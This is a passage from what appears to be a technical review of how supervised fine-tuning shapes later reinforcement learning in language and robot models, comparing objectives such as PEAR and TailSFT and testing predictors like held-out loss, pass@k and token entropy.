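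It is also strange that the stronger starting model finished so far behind Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had not learned from DeepSeek's solutions and reached 63% on MATH-500 after the same plain SFT and GRPO. Mismatch could have caused the collapse, but so could an unsuitable learning rate, prompt format or limit on response length.

### Does mismatch explain the reversals?

Zhang and colleagues point out that PEAR helped most on the distilled model, where they expect the largest mismatch. PEAR raised average accuracy by 25 points there and by only 4 to 6 points on the three other models in that comparison. But this pattern depends on a single model, which also had unusually strong skills to lose. Among the four Qwen3 models, PEAR gained 3 points on the two smaller ones and 5 on the two larger ones, although the larger models probably write more like Qwen3-8B, which should make their mismatch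 smaller. Measuring the mismatch for each model would be a better test.

Zhang and colleagues also found that PEAR's gradients were more closely aligned with GRPO's than plain SFT's were. If PEAR is approximately offline RL, we should expect this whether or not mismatch causes reversals. PEAR changed the weights less during RL than the other methods did, but it moved them further from the base model during SFT than plain SFT did. They argue that the direction of the changes matters more than their size. That is reasonable, but it means PEAR doesn't work simply by keeping the model close to the base model.

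A more serious problem is that all the SFT objectives in the puzzle experiments used the same solutions from the same behaviour policy, so every run on a given model started with the same mismatch. The mismatch can explain why the objectives changed order only if some of them are more vulnerable to it than others. TopLogP and DFT both sometimes got worse relative to other objectives during RL, even though both ignore unlikely tokens to some degree, which might be expected to protect them.

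Results from Wang, Salzmann and colleagues count against the reply Zhang and colleagues would make, that the likelihood of a single token is the wrong thing to measure. Their method, PriFT, also sets weights one token at a time, using a frozen copy of the model. Its simplest version, which uses the token's probability as the weight, finished 3.6 points above plain SFT after RL on Qwen3-8B-Base. Zhang and colleagues' single-step weighting finished 6 points below plain SFT on the same model, though with different training data.

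The frozen copy may matter more than the later tokens. DFT's weights reinforce themselves. Wang, Salzmann and colleagues found that example tokens the model already favoured quickly became nearly certain, while unlikely ones became even less likely. Taking the weights from the frozen copy instead of the model in training, with nothing else changed, raised pass@16 after SFT by 14.8 points on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. PEAR also takes its weights from the model in training, so it could create a similar feedback loop.

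### Changing whose text the model learns from

Changing the text itself tests the explanation more directly. *Finetuning with Sampling* (2026) rewrites expert solutions so that they are more likely under the base model. In science, mathematics and open-ended tasks, SFT on the rewritten solutions could generalise better and forget less than SFT on the originals. This is good evidence that mismatch hurts SFT, but it doesn't show how the models would rank after a later RL stage.

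Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RL Starts before RL*, did follow the models through RL. They trained an 8-billion-parameter student model to match a 32-billion-parameter teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. They compared the two models' probabilities on text written by the student in one condition and by the teacher in the other. They also tested two objectives: reverse KL, which penalises the student for giving probability to tokens to which the teacher gives low probability, and forward KL, which penalises it for missing tokens to which the teacher gives high probability. The table shows averages over 20 benchmarks with text and images.

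| Who wrote the text | Objective | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | Reverse KL | 60.7 | 63.0 |
| Student | Forward KL | 60.2 | 64.9 |
| Teacher | Reverse KL | 57.1 | 61.9 |
| Teacher | Forward KL | 56.1 | 59.2 |

Training on the student's own text raised scores with both objectives, by about 4 points before RL and by 1.1 and 5.7 points after it. So a mismatch between the examples and the student's own writing does seem to lower the final score. But it also lowered the score before RL, which makes that score a better guide to the final result.

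The only reversal in the table is between the two objectives used on the student's own text, so a difference in mismatch can't explain it. Reverse KL led by 0.5 points before RL and trailed by 1.9 after it. However, the initial lead was very small, and Dong and colleagues list only one random seed for each stage.

On text-only tasks, a comparison of ordinary SFT on the teacher's solutions with reverse KL on the student's own text showed a clearer reversal.

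| Preparation for RL | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5 | 51.9 |
| Ordinary SFT | 37.8 | 47.5 |
| Reverse KL on the student's text | 37.0 | 59.2 |

SFT had the highest average score before RL and the lowest after it, as the mismatch explanation predicts. But when the student trained on its own text, it also received the teacher's full set of probabilities at each position, whereas SFT gave it only the token the teacher chose. Dong and colleagues stopped each RL run when it showed signs of instability, so some models may have had more RL than others. In Shen's comparison on geometry questions, SFT and a similar kind of training on the student's own text ended with almost the same results, so training on the student's own text doesn't always help.

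SFT can cause problems even when the model wrote the examples itself. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) fine-tuned a base model on its own correct solutions. This still lowered token entropy and worsened pass@64 during RL, although a larger SFT dataset reduced the problem. The harm must have had a cause other than a gap between the model's writing and a teacher's, such as training too long on too few solutions.

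Text closer to the model's own isn't always better preparation either. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, training on the shortest solutions, which were probably the closest to the model's own writing, led to lower final accuracy than training on a random selection. A model may need to train on text somewhat unlike its own to learn a method it doesn't yet use.

*TailSFT* (Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea with a method that does roughly the opposite of PEAR. During SFT, it skips the solutions in each batch whose loss has fallen most since training began, so the updates come from solutions the model has learned less well. PEAR, by contrast, tends to give a solution more weight as the model learns to reproduce it. The table shows pass@1 on MBPP+, a coding benchmark, for OLMo-3 7B with three SFT datasets.

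| SFT dataset | Plain SFT before RL | TailSFT before RL | Plain SFT after RL | TailSFT after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCode | 53.0 | 51.4 | 69.6 | 73.5 |
| Magicoder | 55.4 | 54.6 | 70.5 | 73.2 |
| OpenCodeInstruct | 58.3 | 55.8 | 74.7 | 76.3 |

The order reversed with all three datasets. TailSFT also finished ahead in both mathematics comparisons, where it had already led slightly before RL. Its final leads were 1.2 to 3.9 points, which is small for tests of 120 to 378 problems, but it led in all five comparisons.

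Malladi and colleagues attribute the gain to coverage, which is how many useful solutions the model can still produce in a limited number of attempts. Once the model can readily write a solution, raising that solution's probability further can make other correct solutions less likely. Coverage might also explain some of PEAR's benefit, if PEAR keeps the model from replacing its own workable methods with the behaviour policy's.

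*Beyond SFT-to-RL* (2026) also suggests that the variety of a model's answers matters, as well as how closely they resemble the examples. It adds a stage between SFT and RL that trains the model on its own responses. This stage raised the share of correct answers only from 39.7% to 40.6%, but it raised the share of groups of answers with a useful learning signal from 64.1% to 75.4%. The responses' similarity in meaning to the SFT examples didn't fully explain the improvement after RL.

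## When does RL keep the SFT ranking, and when does it erase it?

RL sometimes reverses the SFT ranking, but in some experiments it brought very different SFT models to almost the same score, and in others the stronger SFT model stayed ahead. The outcome seems to depend on where the lead came from. A lead tends to disappear if the weaker model was held back by habits that RL can easily correct, such as a faulty answer format or a harmful way of using tools. It tends to last if the stronger model trained on many more good examples. No study has tested this explanation directly, and the studies behind it differ in models, tasks and RL settings.

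### Faulty solutions that RL repaired

Misra and colleagues found the most complete erasure when they compared 361 versions of the GSM8K training solutions. Average accuracy after SFT fell from 43.6% with correct solutions to 13.8% when every solution was faulty. After GRPO, correct solutions led to an average of 60.7%, and the average at every level of corruption was within 0.5 points of that.

Some of the damage was shallow. One type of faulty example had correct working but a wrong final answer. It lowered accuracy the most, so it probably produced the worst SFT model, which solved almost no problems. If so, RL only had to teach that model to copy its own result into the last line.

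Even that was a difficult start, because the worst model's accuracy was about 0.02% per attempt. At that rate, only about one in 600 groups of eight answers would have contained a correct one. But Misra and colleagues ran GRPO for 40,000 steps, while Aphale and Liu stopped after 400. Even at the initial rate, 40,000 steps would have been enough to produce dozens of groups with a correct answer.

Misra and colleagues think that SFT mainly teaches the form of a solution, while RL teaches the reasoning. They tested this idea with three-line addition examples whose planted errors left the form intact. One example gives 26 as the sum of 655 and 115. GRPO brought the model to 69.3% after SFT on eight wrong additions, but to only 35.0% without SFT.

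Part of that gap is probably due to formatting. The grader accepted an answer only if it followed a particular marker, and the model without SFT wrote poorly formatted solutions. That model still solved 80.1% of the problems when given 32 attempts at each.

Misra and colleagues tried 12 sets of additions, with 8 to 256 examples each, so their result is unlikely to come from one lucky run. Nearly all the resulting models finished above every model trained on GSM8K solutions, except with the set of eight correct additions. Misra and colleagues suggest that longer training on one style of solution had restricted what RL could explore.

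These results may not carry over to harder tasks. The 1-billion-parameter model already solved 22% of GSM8K on a single attempt before any SFT, so it had learned much of the necessary arithmetic in pretraining. On problems that need an unfamiliar method, RL might never replace a wrong method with the right one. The main measure, pass@2, also favours inconsistent models.

### Three tool-using models that finished level

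Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PRIOR*, fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, which accepts images and text. The model could use one tool to enlarge part of an image and another to run Python code. Each copy learned from 2,000 examples. All three shared the same 500 examples without tool calls. The 1,500 others each contained one tool call for the first copy, two or three for the second, and at least four for the third. All three copies then received the same GRPO training for 32 updates.

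The table shows accuracy on 6,431 questions, in percent, and how often the models used a tool when they could.

| Calls per tool-using example | Stage | Accuracy with tools | Accuracy without tools | Attempts that used a tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Before RL | 59.3 | 59.7 | 67.7 |
| 1 | After RL | 67.7 | 67.7 | 75.0 |
| 2–3 | Before RL | 47.4 | 62.1 | 58.5 |
| 2–3 | After RL | 67.7 | 70.6 | 20.8 |
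| 4 or more | Before RL | 43.5 | 63.5 | 50.6 |
| 4 or more | After RL | 66.2 | 68.9 | 5.4 |

With tools available, RL reduced a 16-point gap between the models to 1.4 points, which is within the margin of error of about 1.6 for independent tests. Although their scores were now similar, the single-call model kept using tools, while the model that had learned to make at least four calls almost stopped using them.

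Before RL, that many-call model scored 20 points higher without tools than with them, so it could gain most of its 22.8 points just by not using them. It also ranked last with tools and first without them before RL. Its low score with tools was therefore a poor measure of its underlying ability.

Hu, Lee and colleagues suspect that the many-call examples contained too little reasoning before each call. The three datasets had roughly the same total amount of text, so the many-call examples had less reasoning per call, averaging 161 tokens compared with 623 in the single-call examples. When the researchers trained on only the many-call examples with the most reasoning per call, repeating them to keep the amount of training about the same, accuracy after RL rose from 66.2% to 69.8%.

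A random selection with a similar mix of sources, tools and lengths reached 68.4%, so most of the gain may have come from the mix rather than the extra reasoning. Hu, Lee and colleagues tested the reasoning more directly by cutting about half of it before each call and leaving the rest of the examples unchanged, which lowered final accuracy from 67.9% to 65.9%. Either way, a different selection from the same examples produced a better final model, so the three original models hadn't reached a limit that applies to every SFT dataset.

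### Ideal RL would never reverse a ranking

Hu, Lee and colleagues also prove that, under simplified conditions, RL preserves the order of two models. Take a single question, and let A be a model's probability of answering it correctly. Suppose RL changes the probability p of each possible answer at the rate

(R − A) × p

where R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Adding this up over all the correct answers gives the rate at which accuracy itself changes, A(1 − A). It follows that the odds of a correct answer, A/(1 − A), grow by the same factor for every model that gets the same amount of training.

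Suppose two models start at 20% and 50%, so their odds are 0.25 and 1. Multiplying both odds by 10 brings the models to 71% and 91%, and multiplying them by 100 brings the models to 96% and 99%. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 20 and then to 3, but the weaker model never overtakes the stronger one.

Real RL differs from this in at least two ways. It learns only from the answers it samples, so it may miss a correct answer that the model rarely produces. Updating one answer also changes the probabilities of others, because they share the same weights. Silent groups and plasticity loss break these assumptions, so they could cause reversals.

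The simplified rule also predicts much less compression than Hu, Lee and colleagues observed. Given the single-call model's rise from 59% to 68%, the rule predicts that the many-call model would rise from 43% to only about 52%, but it reached 66%. The prediction is approximate because the rule applies to one question at a time, but the difference is large.

The rule does explain why tool use rises or falls. Under the rule, the share of attempts that use a tool grows only if those attempts succeed more often than attempts without one. Otherwise the share falls, even if the model is getting better at using tools.

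### A stronger SFT model that stayed ahead

*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, one of the papers that Kang and colleagues cite for the usual assumption, also tests it. A team at Nvidia fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on seven datasets of 36,000 to 2.2 million examples, then ran the same mathematics RL on two of the resulting models. The model trained on the largest dataset led the other by 6.6 points on the 2024 AIME before RL and by 1.6 after it. On the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, its lead fell from 5.5 points to 1.6, even though RL used only mathematics problems.

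The final AIME lead could be due to chance. The paper gives a standard deviation of 0.7 points for a score averaged over 64 attempts at each question, so the margin of error for the difference between two scores is about 1.9 points. That margin doesn't account for variation between RL runs or the small number of AIME questions.

A larger comparison in the same paper gives better evidence that an SFT lead can last. The Nvidia team had previously used the same RL method and problems to train DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek had fine-tuned from the same pretrained model Nvidia used. The table shows how far Nvidia's SFT model led DeepSeek's, in percentage points, before and after the full RL pipeline. It starts with the benchmark on which Nvidia's model scored lowest before RL.

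| Benchmark | Nvidia model's score before RL | Lead before RL | Lead after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT 2025 | 31.1 | 4.8 | 9.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 43.8 | 9.7 | 8.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 48.4 | 9.4 | 11.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 48.8 | 11.2 | 5.4 |
| BRUMO 2025 | 59.4 | 8.2 | 7.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 62.0 | 6.5 | 3.6 |
| EvalPlus | 83.4 | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| MATH-500 | 94.1 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

The stronger SFT model stayed ahead on all eight benchmarks, and its lead grew on two of the three hardest. The lead almost disappeared on EvalPlus, an easier coding test where both final models scored about 85%. Some of the narrowing between models in other studies may therefore reflect easy benchmarks rather than equally capable models. The age of the tests might matter too, since the lead held up better on AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench v6 than on their older versions, which, according to the paper, are more likely to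 have leaked into training data.

*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* adds the condition that RL itself must work well. After the second stage of RL, the same SFT model scored 64.6% on the 2024 AIME with a rollout temperature of 0.6, 67.6% with 0.85 and 65.3% with 1.0. That 3-point range is nearly twice the final 1.6-point gap between the two SFT models, so an unsuitable temperature could easily reverse their ranking. The paper recommends choosing a temperature that keeps the model's token entropy around 0.3.

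### How long to train before switching

Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning*, also found that stronger SFT models stayed ahead after RL. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on five sets of DeepSeek-R1 solutions, then ran up to 200 steps of a DAPO variant. The table shows the best scores, in percent, on a collection of mathematics tests.

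| SFT examples | SFT only | SFT, then RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 24.0 | 24.9 |
| 102,000, easy | 52.0 | 53.7 |
| 102,000, mixed | 53.2 | 55.1 |
| 102,000, hard | 55.3 | 56.3 |
| 889,000 | 67.1 | 70.1 |

RL kept the order of all five and slightly widened the gap between first and last. About 60% of the test problems came from GSM8K, the benchmark on which Misra and colleagues saw RL erase a large gap. The results probably differ partly because Ding and colleagues ran RL for a much shorter time, and partly because Llama-3.2-3B began with less of the necessary skill. It scored 2.3% before any training, and a similar RL run without SFT left it at 2.2%.

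For Qwen2.5-7B, Ding and colleagues looked at when to stop SFT and switch to RL. They started RL from many checkpoints, fitted an S-shaped curve to each run's accuracy, and used the curve to estimate the score that unlimited RL would reach. They call this estimate the ceiling. Their advice depends on the held-out loss:

- Keep training while the loss is still falling.
- Switch once it is within 2% of its minimum.
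- With a small or easy dataset, a rise of up to 10% above the minimum is acceptable.
- Stop before it rises further.

With 889,000 examples, the checkpoint after about six epochs had the highest ceiling, 85.7%, compared with 81.1% for a much earlier checkpoint. Six epochs is well beyond the two that were enough in Kang and colleagues' experiments on Mistral-NeMo-12B, but both studies found that too much repetition eventually hurts. When Ding and colleagues kept training on the easy examples until the held-out loss had risen by more than 10%, the ceiling fell rapidly.

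The evidence against switching to RL early is weaker than Ding and colleagues suggest. They write that switching early is consistently worse, but the earliest checkpoint in the 889,000-example run had an estimated ceiling of 84.8%, higher than any of the next five. With the hard examples, three successive checkpoints had estimated ceilings of 78.1%, 85.2% and 80.6%. Such large jumps probably come from the curve fitting rather than real changes in the model.

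If we take the estimates at face value, the post-SFT score was a useful guide to the ceiling. Across the 12 checkpoints from the largest dataset, the rank correlation between the two was 0.70, similar to what Kang and colleagues found. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest SFT score would have given the best ceiling for two of the five datasets and a ceiling within 0.6 points of the best for two more. For the hard examples, it would have given a ceiling 4.6 points below the best, but only because of the suspicious 85.2%.

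### Short or restricted RL in robot control

Which starting point looks better can depend on the length of the RL stage. Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov (2026), in *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning*, trained OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. They ran Proximal Policy Optimization either from a version already trained on a few demonstrations or from one with further SFT on 2,000 demonstrations. The table shows the percentage success rates in simulation. The unfamiliar conditions change what the robot sees, the wording of its instructions or the movements it has to make.

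| Training | Familiar conditions | All unfamiliar conditions | Unfamiliar movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further SFT only | 82 | 62 | 46 |
| Further SFT, then 1 million RL steps | 87 | 69 | 51 |
| 1 million RL steps | 75 | 64 | 67 |
| 2 million RL steps | 92 | 77 | 82 |

After a million steps, the model with further SFT was ahead overall but 16 points behind on unfamiliar movements. It had started higher and was learning slowly. Poyarkov and colleagues don't report a two-million-step run from that model, so it might have fallen behind overall or kept pace.

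They suggest that fitting the demonstrations closely had made the model's weights harder for RL to adapt. Results improved when they started RL from the less-trained version and penalised it early on for differing from the SFT model's choices. After a million steps, this version scored 93% in familiar conditions and 77% in unfamiliar ones. The SFT model had therefore learned something useful, even though its weights were a poor starting point for RL. Each result comes from only one or two training runs.

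Early RL scores can be misleading in a similar way for language models. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, a first RL stage that limited responses to 8,000 tokens lowered accuracy on the 2025 AIME from 48.4% to 44.6%. But after the next stage, the model reached 56.7%, while a model that had skipped the first stage levelled off at 51.8%.

Some setups also limit what RL can change. In *Finetuning VLAs for Dexterous Manipulation*, Kuramshin, Cloutier and colleagues (2026) taught a simulated robot hand to press a coffee machine's button and screw in a light bulb. Their model generates movements from random noise. During RL, they kept its weights fixed and trained a small separate model to choose the noise, so RL could only select among movements the SFT model could already generate.

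One study compared five ways of fine-tuning the model, with four checkpoints of each. Success before RL didn't predict success after it on the light-bulb task, and the two were negatively correlated on the coffee-machine task. This makes sense because success before RL is an average over random noise, whereas RL only needs to find some noise that reliably works. A model that usually fails can therefore be a good starting point if RL can easily find the noise that makes it succeed.

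Training only the part of the model that generates movements, and leaving its vision and language parts unchanged, worked best. At one light-bulb checkpoint, this version succeeded every time after RL in the positions used for training, while no other version exceeded 33%. Kuramshin and colleagues repeated the RL stage three times but fine-tuned each version only once. Some early checkpoints succeeded by turning the bulb with the palm instead of grasping it, which might not work on a real robot.

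### Outcomes by condition

The table groups the main results by condition. Most conditions were not tested separately, so a row describes what happened in a particular setting and may not identify the cause.

| Condition | Setting | Outcome | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT length | Many passes through the same examples | Often a reversal | Several studies, including Kang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues |
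| SFT length | Many more examples | Order usually kept, often with a smaller lead; little final gain on Qwen3-4B | Several studies, including *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* and Ding and colleagues |
| Starting success rate | Almost zero, followed by long RL | Compression | One study: Misra and colleagues |
| Starting success rate | 35% to 41% on DeepSeek-Coder | Compression | One study: Aphale and Liu |
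| Model family | Two sizes of Qwen3 with the same loss functions | TopLogP near the bottom on one, first on the other | One study: Zhang and colleagues |
| Data source | Solutions with planted errors | Compression | One study: Misra and colleagues |
| Data source | Examples with different numbers of tool calls | Compression | One study: Hu, Lee and colleagues |
| Data source | A teacher's text or the student's own | Order kept in one comparison, reversed in another | One study: Dong and colleagues |
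| RL budget | One million steps of robot training | SFT lead kept overall, but not on unfamiliar movements | One study: Poyarkov and colleagues |
| RL budget | RL can't change the model's weights | No positive link, or a negative one | One study: Kuramshin and colleagues |
| Task difficulty | Recent competition mathematics | Lead kept, and larger on two of three tests | One study: *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* |
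| Task difficulty | Easier coding problems | Compression | One study: *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* |

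## What can be measured before RL to predict the result after it?

Loss on held-out examples and pass@k with a large k have both predicted the result of RL better than the post-SFT score has. The evidence comes mostly from Kang and colleagues' mathematics experiments, which varied the SFT data and the number of epochs. Neither measurement has been convincingly shown to predict the result when models differ in their SFT objective. Token entropy takes far less compute to measure, but the evidence that it predicts the result of RL is weaker.

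Developers mostly have to assess for themselves whether a starting model suits RL. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reviews 14 software frameworks for RL training and lists no mechanism for doing this in any of them.

### Held-out loss

Held-out loss is cheap to measure because the model only has to assign probabilities to stored text, without generating any.

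As its held-out loss rises, a model gives less probability to good solutions it hasn't memorised, and RL can reinforce only solutions the model still produces. Kang and colleagues found that models with a higher held-out loss gained less from RL, even when their accuracy after SFT was higher. They suggest discarding any SFT model that has both a lower score and a higher held-out loss than another candidate.

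Held-out loss can't be used to compare models trained on different datasets, because some text is easier to predict than other text. A model trained on short, repetitive solutions may have a low loss on held-out solutions of the same kind, while a better model trained on long, varied ones has a higher loss on its own held-out set. Testing both models on the same set doesn't solve the problem, because the set will resemble one model's training data more than the other's. Kang and colleagues therefore used held-out loss only for models trained on samples from the same dataset.

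Comparing SFT objectives probably causes a similar problem. TopLogP, for example, ignores tokens below a probability cut-off. If the probability of such a token falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, its loss doubles from 4.6 to 9.2, even if the model solves as many problems as before. Zhang and colleagues don't report held-out loss for their objectives, so we can't tell from their experiments how much this matters.

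Small differences in loss may not be informative either. *Z-1* (2026), a robotics project, started RL from a stable checkpoint with a held-out loss of about 0.01 rather than from the one with the lowest loss, reasoning that small differences near convergence don't necessarily predict how well the robot will perform. Ding and colleagues' advice to switch to RL when the loss is within 2% of its minimum allows for the same uncertainty.

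### Pass@k with many attempts

Kang and colleagues estimated pass@64 by generating 256 answers to each question. This takes a lot of compute, since MATH-500 alone requires 128,000 answers per SFT model, but much less than several RL runs of up to five days each.

Pass@k is used as a predictor because GRPO can improve on a problem only if the model sometimes solves it. In these experiments, the model sampled 16 answers per problem and went through the problems three times during RL, so it had 48 attempts at each. Pass@64 therefore roughly estimates the share of similar problems that the model would solve at least once during RL.

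*Primitives and Paths* supports this reasoning with experiments on three small models. Some checkpoints could reliably carry out each step of a task separately but never produced a complete solution during RL, and they did not improve. A modest amount of training on complete solutions was enough for RL to improve performance substantially.

The next table shows how well each measurement predicted the final scores in Kang and colleagues' experiments. The first number in each cell is the rank correlation, and the second is R².

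| What varied | Model | SFT models | Pass@1 | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and epochs | Llama3-8B | 16 | 0.75 / 0.64 | 0.94 / 0.88 | 0.95 / 0.88 |
| Number of examples and epochs | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 10 | 0.78 / 0.29 | 0.90 / 0.79 | 0.92 / 0.57 |
| Which examples | Llama3-8B | 17 | 0.69 / 0.58 | – | 0.94 / 0.92 |
| Which examples | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 12 | 0.70 / 0.73 | – | 0.98 / 0.98 |

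To calculate R², they fitted a straight line between the measurement and the final score for a random half of the SFT models, then used the line to predict the final scores of the other half. They repeated this with 100 random splits and averaged the results. This is a fairer test than fitting a line to all the models, because the line is tested on scores it wasn't fitted to.

The largest improvement was on Mistral-NeMo-12B, where held-out loss raised R² from 0.29 to 0.79. But each line was fitted to only five models and used to predict five others, and R² varied widely from split to split. Repeating the split 100 times doesn't add models. With only ten models, the rank correlations are uncertain too. A rough 95% interval runs from about 0.3 to 0.95 for a correlation of 0.78, and from about 0.7 to 0.98 for 0.92. The better evidence for pass@64 is that it beat pass@1 in all four comparisons,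 on both measures.

In the Llama results, the rank correlation of 0.94 for the choice of examples should be interpreted with care because it is an average over three groups of only about six models each. With six models, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers a perfect correlation to 0.94. The groups differ in SFT compute, and separating them is still useful because it removes the easy comparisons between models with a little SFT and models with a lot.

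The R² values for Pass@1 also seem inconsistent. The average was 0.64 on models left out of the fit, but R² was only 0.43 when Kang and colleagues fitted a line to all the Llama models together. A line should normally fit the models used to draw it better than models it hasn't seen, so the two figures may cover different sets of models.

Averaging the predictions from held-out loss and pass@64 raised the rank correlation to 0.97 on Llama3-8B but did not help on Mistral-NeMo-12B. A developer who only wants to rank SFT models can use pass@64 without running any RL. To predict the final scores, the developer first has to run RL on a few of the models to fit the line. With three such runs, the average R² for pass@64 ranged from 0.52 to 0.94 across the four experiments.

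Cheng and colleagues also used pass@k, along with response length, to choose a starting point for RL on their tool-using model. They used the two measurements to tell when useful learning gave way to copying the teacher, and chose the checkpoint from epoch 8. Of the three checkpoints they tested, it was the only one that didn't collapse during RL. They give no numerical cut-off, and three checkpoints are too few to show how often the rule would work.

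### Does pass@k fail when the SFT objective changes?

Zhang and colleagues tried two similar measurements on their logic-puzzle models: pass@128 and majority voting, which samples many answers and keeps the most common one. They report that neither measurement consistently ranked the SFT objectives in the same order as their results after RL.

The table gives the rank correlation between each measurement and pass@1 after RL on the 1.7-billion-parameter model. Only nine models, two of them trained with PEAR, have all the necessary scores.

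| Measurement before RL | All nine models | Without PEAR | Without PEAR and plain SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | +0.47 | +0.13 | −0.41 |
| Pass@128 | −0.47 | +0.06 | +0.74 |
| Majority vote | −0.45 | −0.11 | +0.43 |

Across all nine models, higher pass@128 went with a lower final score, the opposite of what Kang and colleagues found for pass@64, but only because of three models whose scores look wrong. For plain SFT and one PEAR version, pass@128 is lower than pass@8, which is impossible, as described earlier. The other PEAR version has a pass@128 of 32.5%, yet in a separate test of PEAR's clipping limits, the model with the default limits had a pass@64 of 52.5%. Plain SFT's majority-vote score of 0% is also hard to reconcile with its pass@1 of 22.5%.

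Without those three models, pass@128 has a correlation of +0.74 and looks much more useful than pass@1, but this isn't good evidence for it either. A correlation of that size isn't statistically significant with only six models, and five of them have a pass@128 between 55% and 60%, a range of four puzzles out of 80. The model with light KL regularisation, which had the best final score among the existing objectives, has no pass@128 score.

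Aphale and Liu found a different weakness in pass@64 when they varied the length of SFT on their smaller coding model. Average pass@64 before RL barely changed between 1 and 5.8 epochs, but the peak pass@10 during RL fell steeply. They argue that pass@k at a large k measures whether a model can ever solve a problem, not how reliably it does so.

Pass@64 correlated positively with the result after RL (rank correlation +0.57 across 15 runs), but the scores were too close together to be useful. The checkpoints' averages differed by at most 3.5 points, or between one and two of the 40 problems, because most of the problems were solvable within 64 attempts. A smaller k or harder problems might have separated the models better, but a smaller k can also mislead. In the same experiment, pass@10 correlated negatively with the result after RL.

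Pass@k may therefore predict the result of RL across datasets and training lengths but not across objectives. A plausible reason is that models trained with the same objective probably spread their probability in similar ways, so a higher pass@k usually means more good solutions. An objective can also raise pass@k by making the model guess more widely, and *Primitives and Paths* warns that a large number of attempts can produce correct answers by accident. RL gains little from reinforcing those answers.

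The existing evidence can't confirm that difference. Zhang and colleagues' comparison has too many doubtful scores and differs from Kang and colleagues' in task, model and number of test questions. Shen's geometry experiment gives some independent reason for caution, since a lead of up to 5.2 points on pass@16 before RL had almost no effect on final accuracy.

### The two-stage entropy test

Aphale and Liu propose a two-stage test that needs no sampled answers. In the first stage, the developer gives the SFT model a set of prompts and calculates its token entropy at the point where it would start to answer. If the average is below 0.18 nats, the model is at high risk of failing during RL. In the second stage, during RL, the developer stops the run if entropy has fallen by more than half between steps 10 and 150. Stopping at step 150 saves 62.5% of a 400-step run.

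The main evidence for the first stage comes from Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, where entropy before RL had a rank correlation of +0.69 with peak pass@10 during RL. This figure comes from five checkpoints with three seeds each, after subtracting each seed's average so that only differences between checkpoints count.

The table shows how the test performed on one seed. The peak scores are averages over all three.

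| SFT epochs | Entropy before RL | Drop by step 150 | Flagged before RL | Flagged at step 150 | Peak pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.249 | 24% | No | No | 0.806 |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 44% | Yes | No | 0.750 |
| 2.9 | 0.137 | 56% | Yes | Yes | 0.671 |
| 3.8 | 0.192 | 28% | No | No | 0.608 |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 64% | Yes | Yes | 0.481 |

Both stages flagged the worst checkpoint, but neither flagged the second-worst, at 3.8 epochs. The first stage also flagged the 1.9-epoch checkpoint, which Aphale and Liu recommend and which had the highest pass@10 after RL in the larger evaluation. When entropy is averaged over the three seeds, the 0.18 threshold flags every checkpoint except the first.

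This casts doubt on their estimate of the benefit. They write that replacing the usual choice with entropy screening raises pass@10 after RL by 0.090, from 0.553 to 0.643. But 0.643 is the score of the 1.9-epoch checkpoint. The one-epoch checkpoint had the highest entropy and scored 0.597, so choosing by entropy would have raised pass@10 by 0.044.

Entropy also ranked the five checkpoints less accurately than the number of epochs did, which ranked them perfectly because the average peak fell with every increase in SFT length. Entropy would be more useful if it could show when a new model has had too much SFT, but that requires a threshold that works for models other than the one used to set it.

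On DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, average entropy stayed above the 0.18 threshold at all four checkpoints, and all four improved, as the test predicts. But entropy at the 5.8-epoch checkpoint averaged 0.185 with a range of 0.044 across seeds, so at least one seed must have been below the threshold. Testing that seed alone would have given a false alarm, since none of the checkpoint's runs peaked below 0.85.

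Aphale and Liu acknowledge that the exact threshold may not carry over to other models, but they still expect lower entropy to lead to worse results. On DeepSeek, checkpoints with lower average entropy tended to do better, with a rank correlation of −0.8 between average entropy and average peak pass@10. This is weak evidence of a real reversal, since there were only four checkpoints and their final results were nearly equal, but it doesn't support the expected ordering.

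High entropy isn't always a good sign either, as the label-smoothed model's failure showed. Entropy before RL is probably more useful for flagging models that need closer inspection than for ranking candidates.

Early RL measurements may be more informative. Entropy at step 10 had a correlation of +0.82 with the peak, higher than the correlations for entropy before RL and for the drop by step 150. Accuracy also differed early in the runs that Aphale and Liu describe in detail. At step 50, the one-epoch model had a pass@10 of 0.748, compared with 0.527 for the 5.8-epoch model, so a short trial run could have identified the weaker model 100 steps before the second stage of the test. However, Kang and colleagues warn that the model that improves fastest early on may not finish first.

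### Distance from the original model

One might expect a model that has changed less during SFT to be easier to improve during RL. Zhang and colleagues measured the amount of change in three ways:

- **KL divergence** compares the token probabilities of the SFT model with those of the original model, here on 269 puzzle solutions.
- **Update sparsity** is the share of weights that changed by less than a small threshold.
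- **Spectral drift** splits each weight matrix into directions with a strength for each, and measures how far the strengths moved relative to their original size. If two strengths go from 3 and 4 to 3 and 5, the drift is 0.2.

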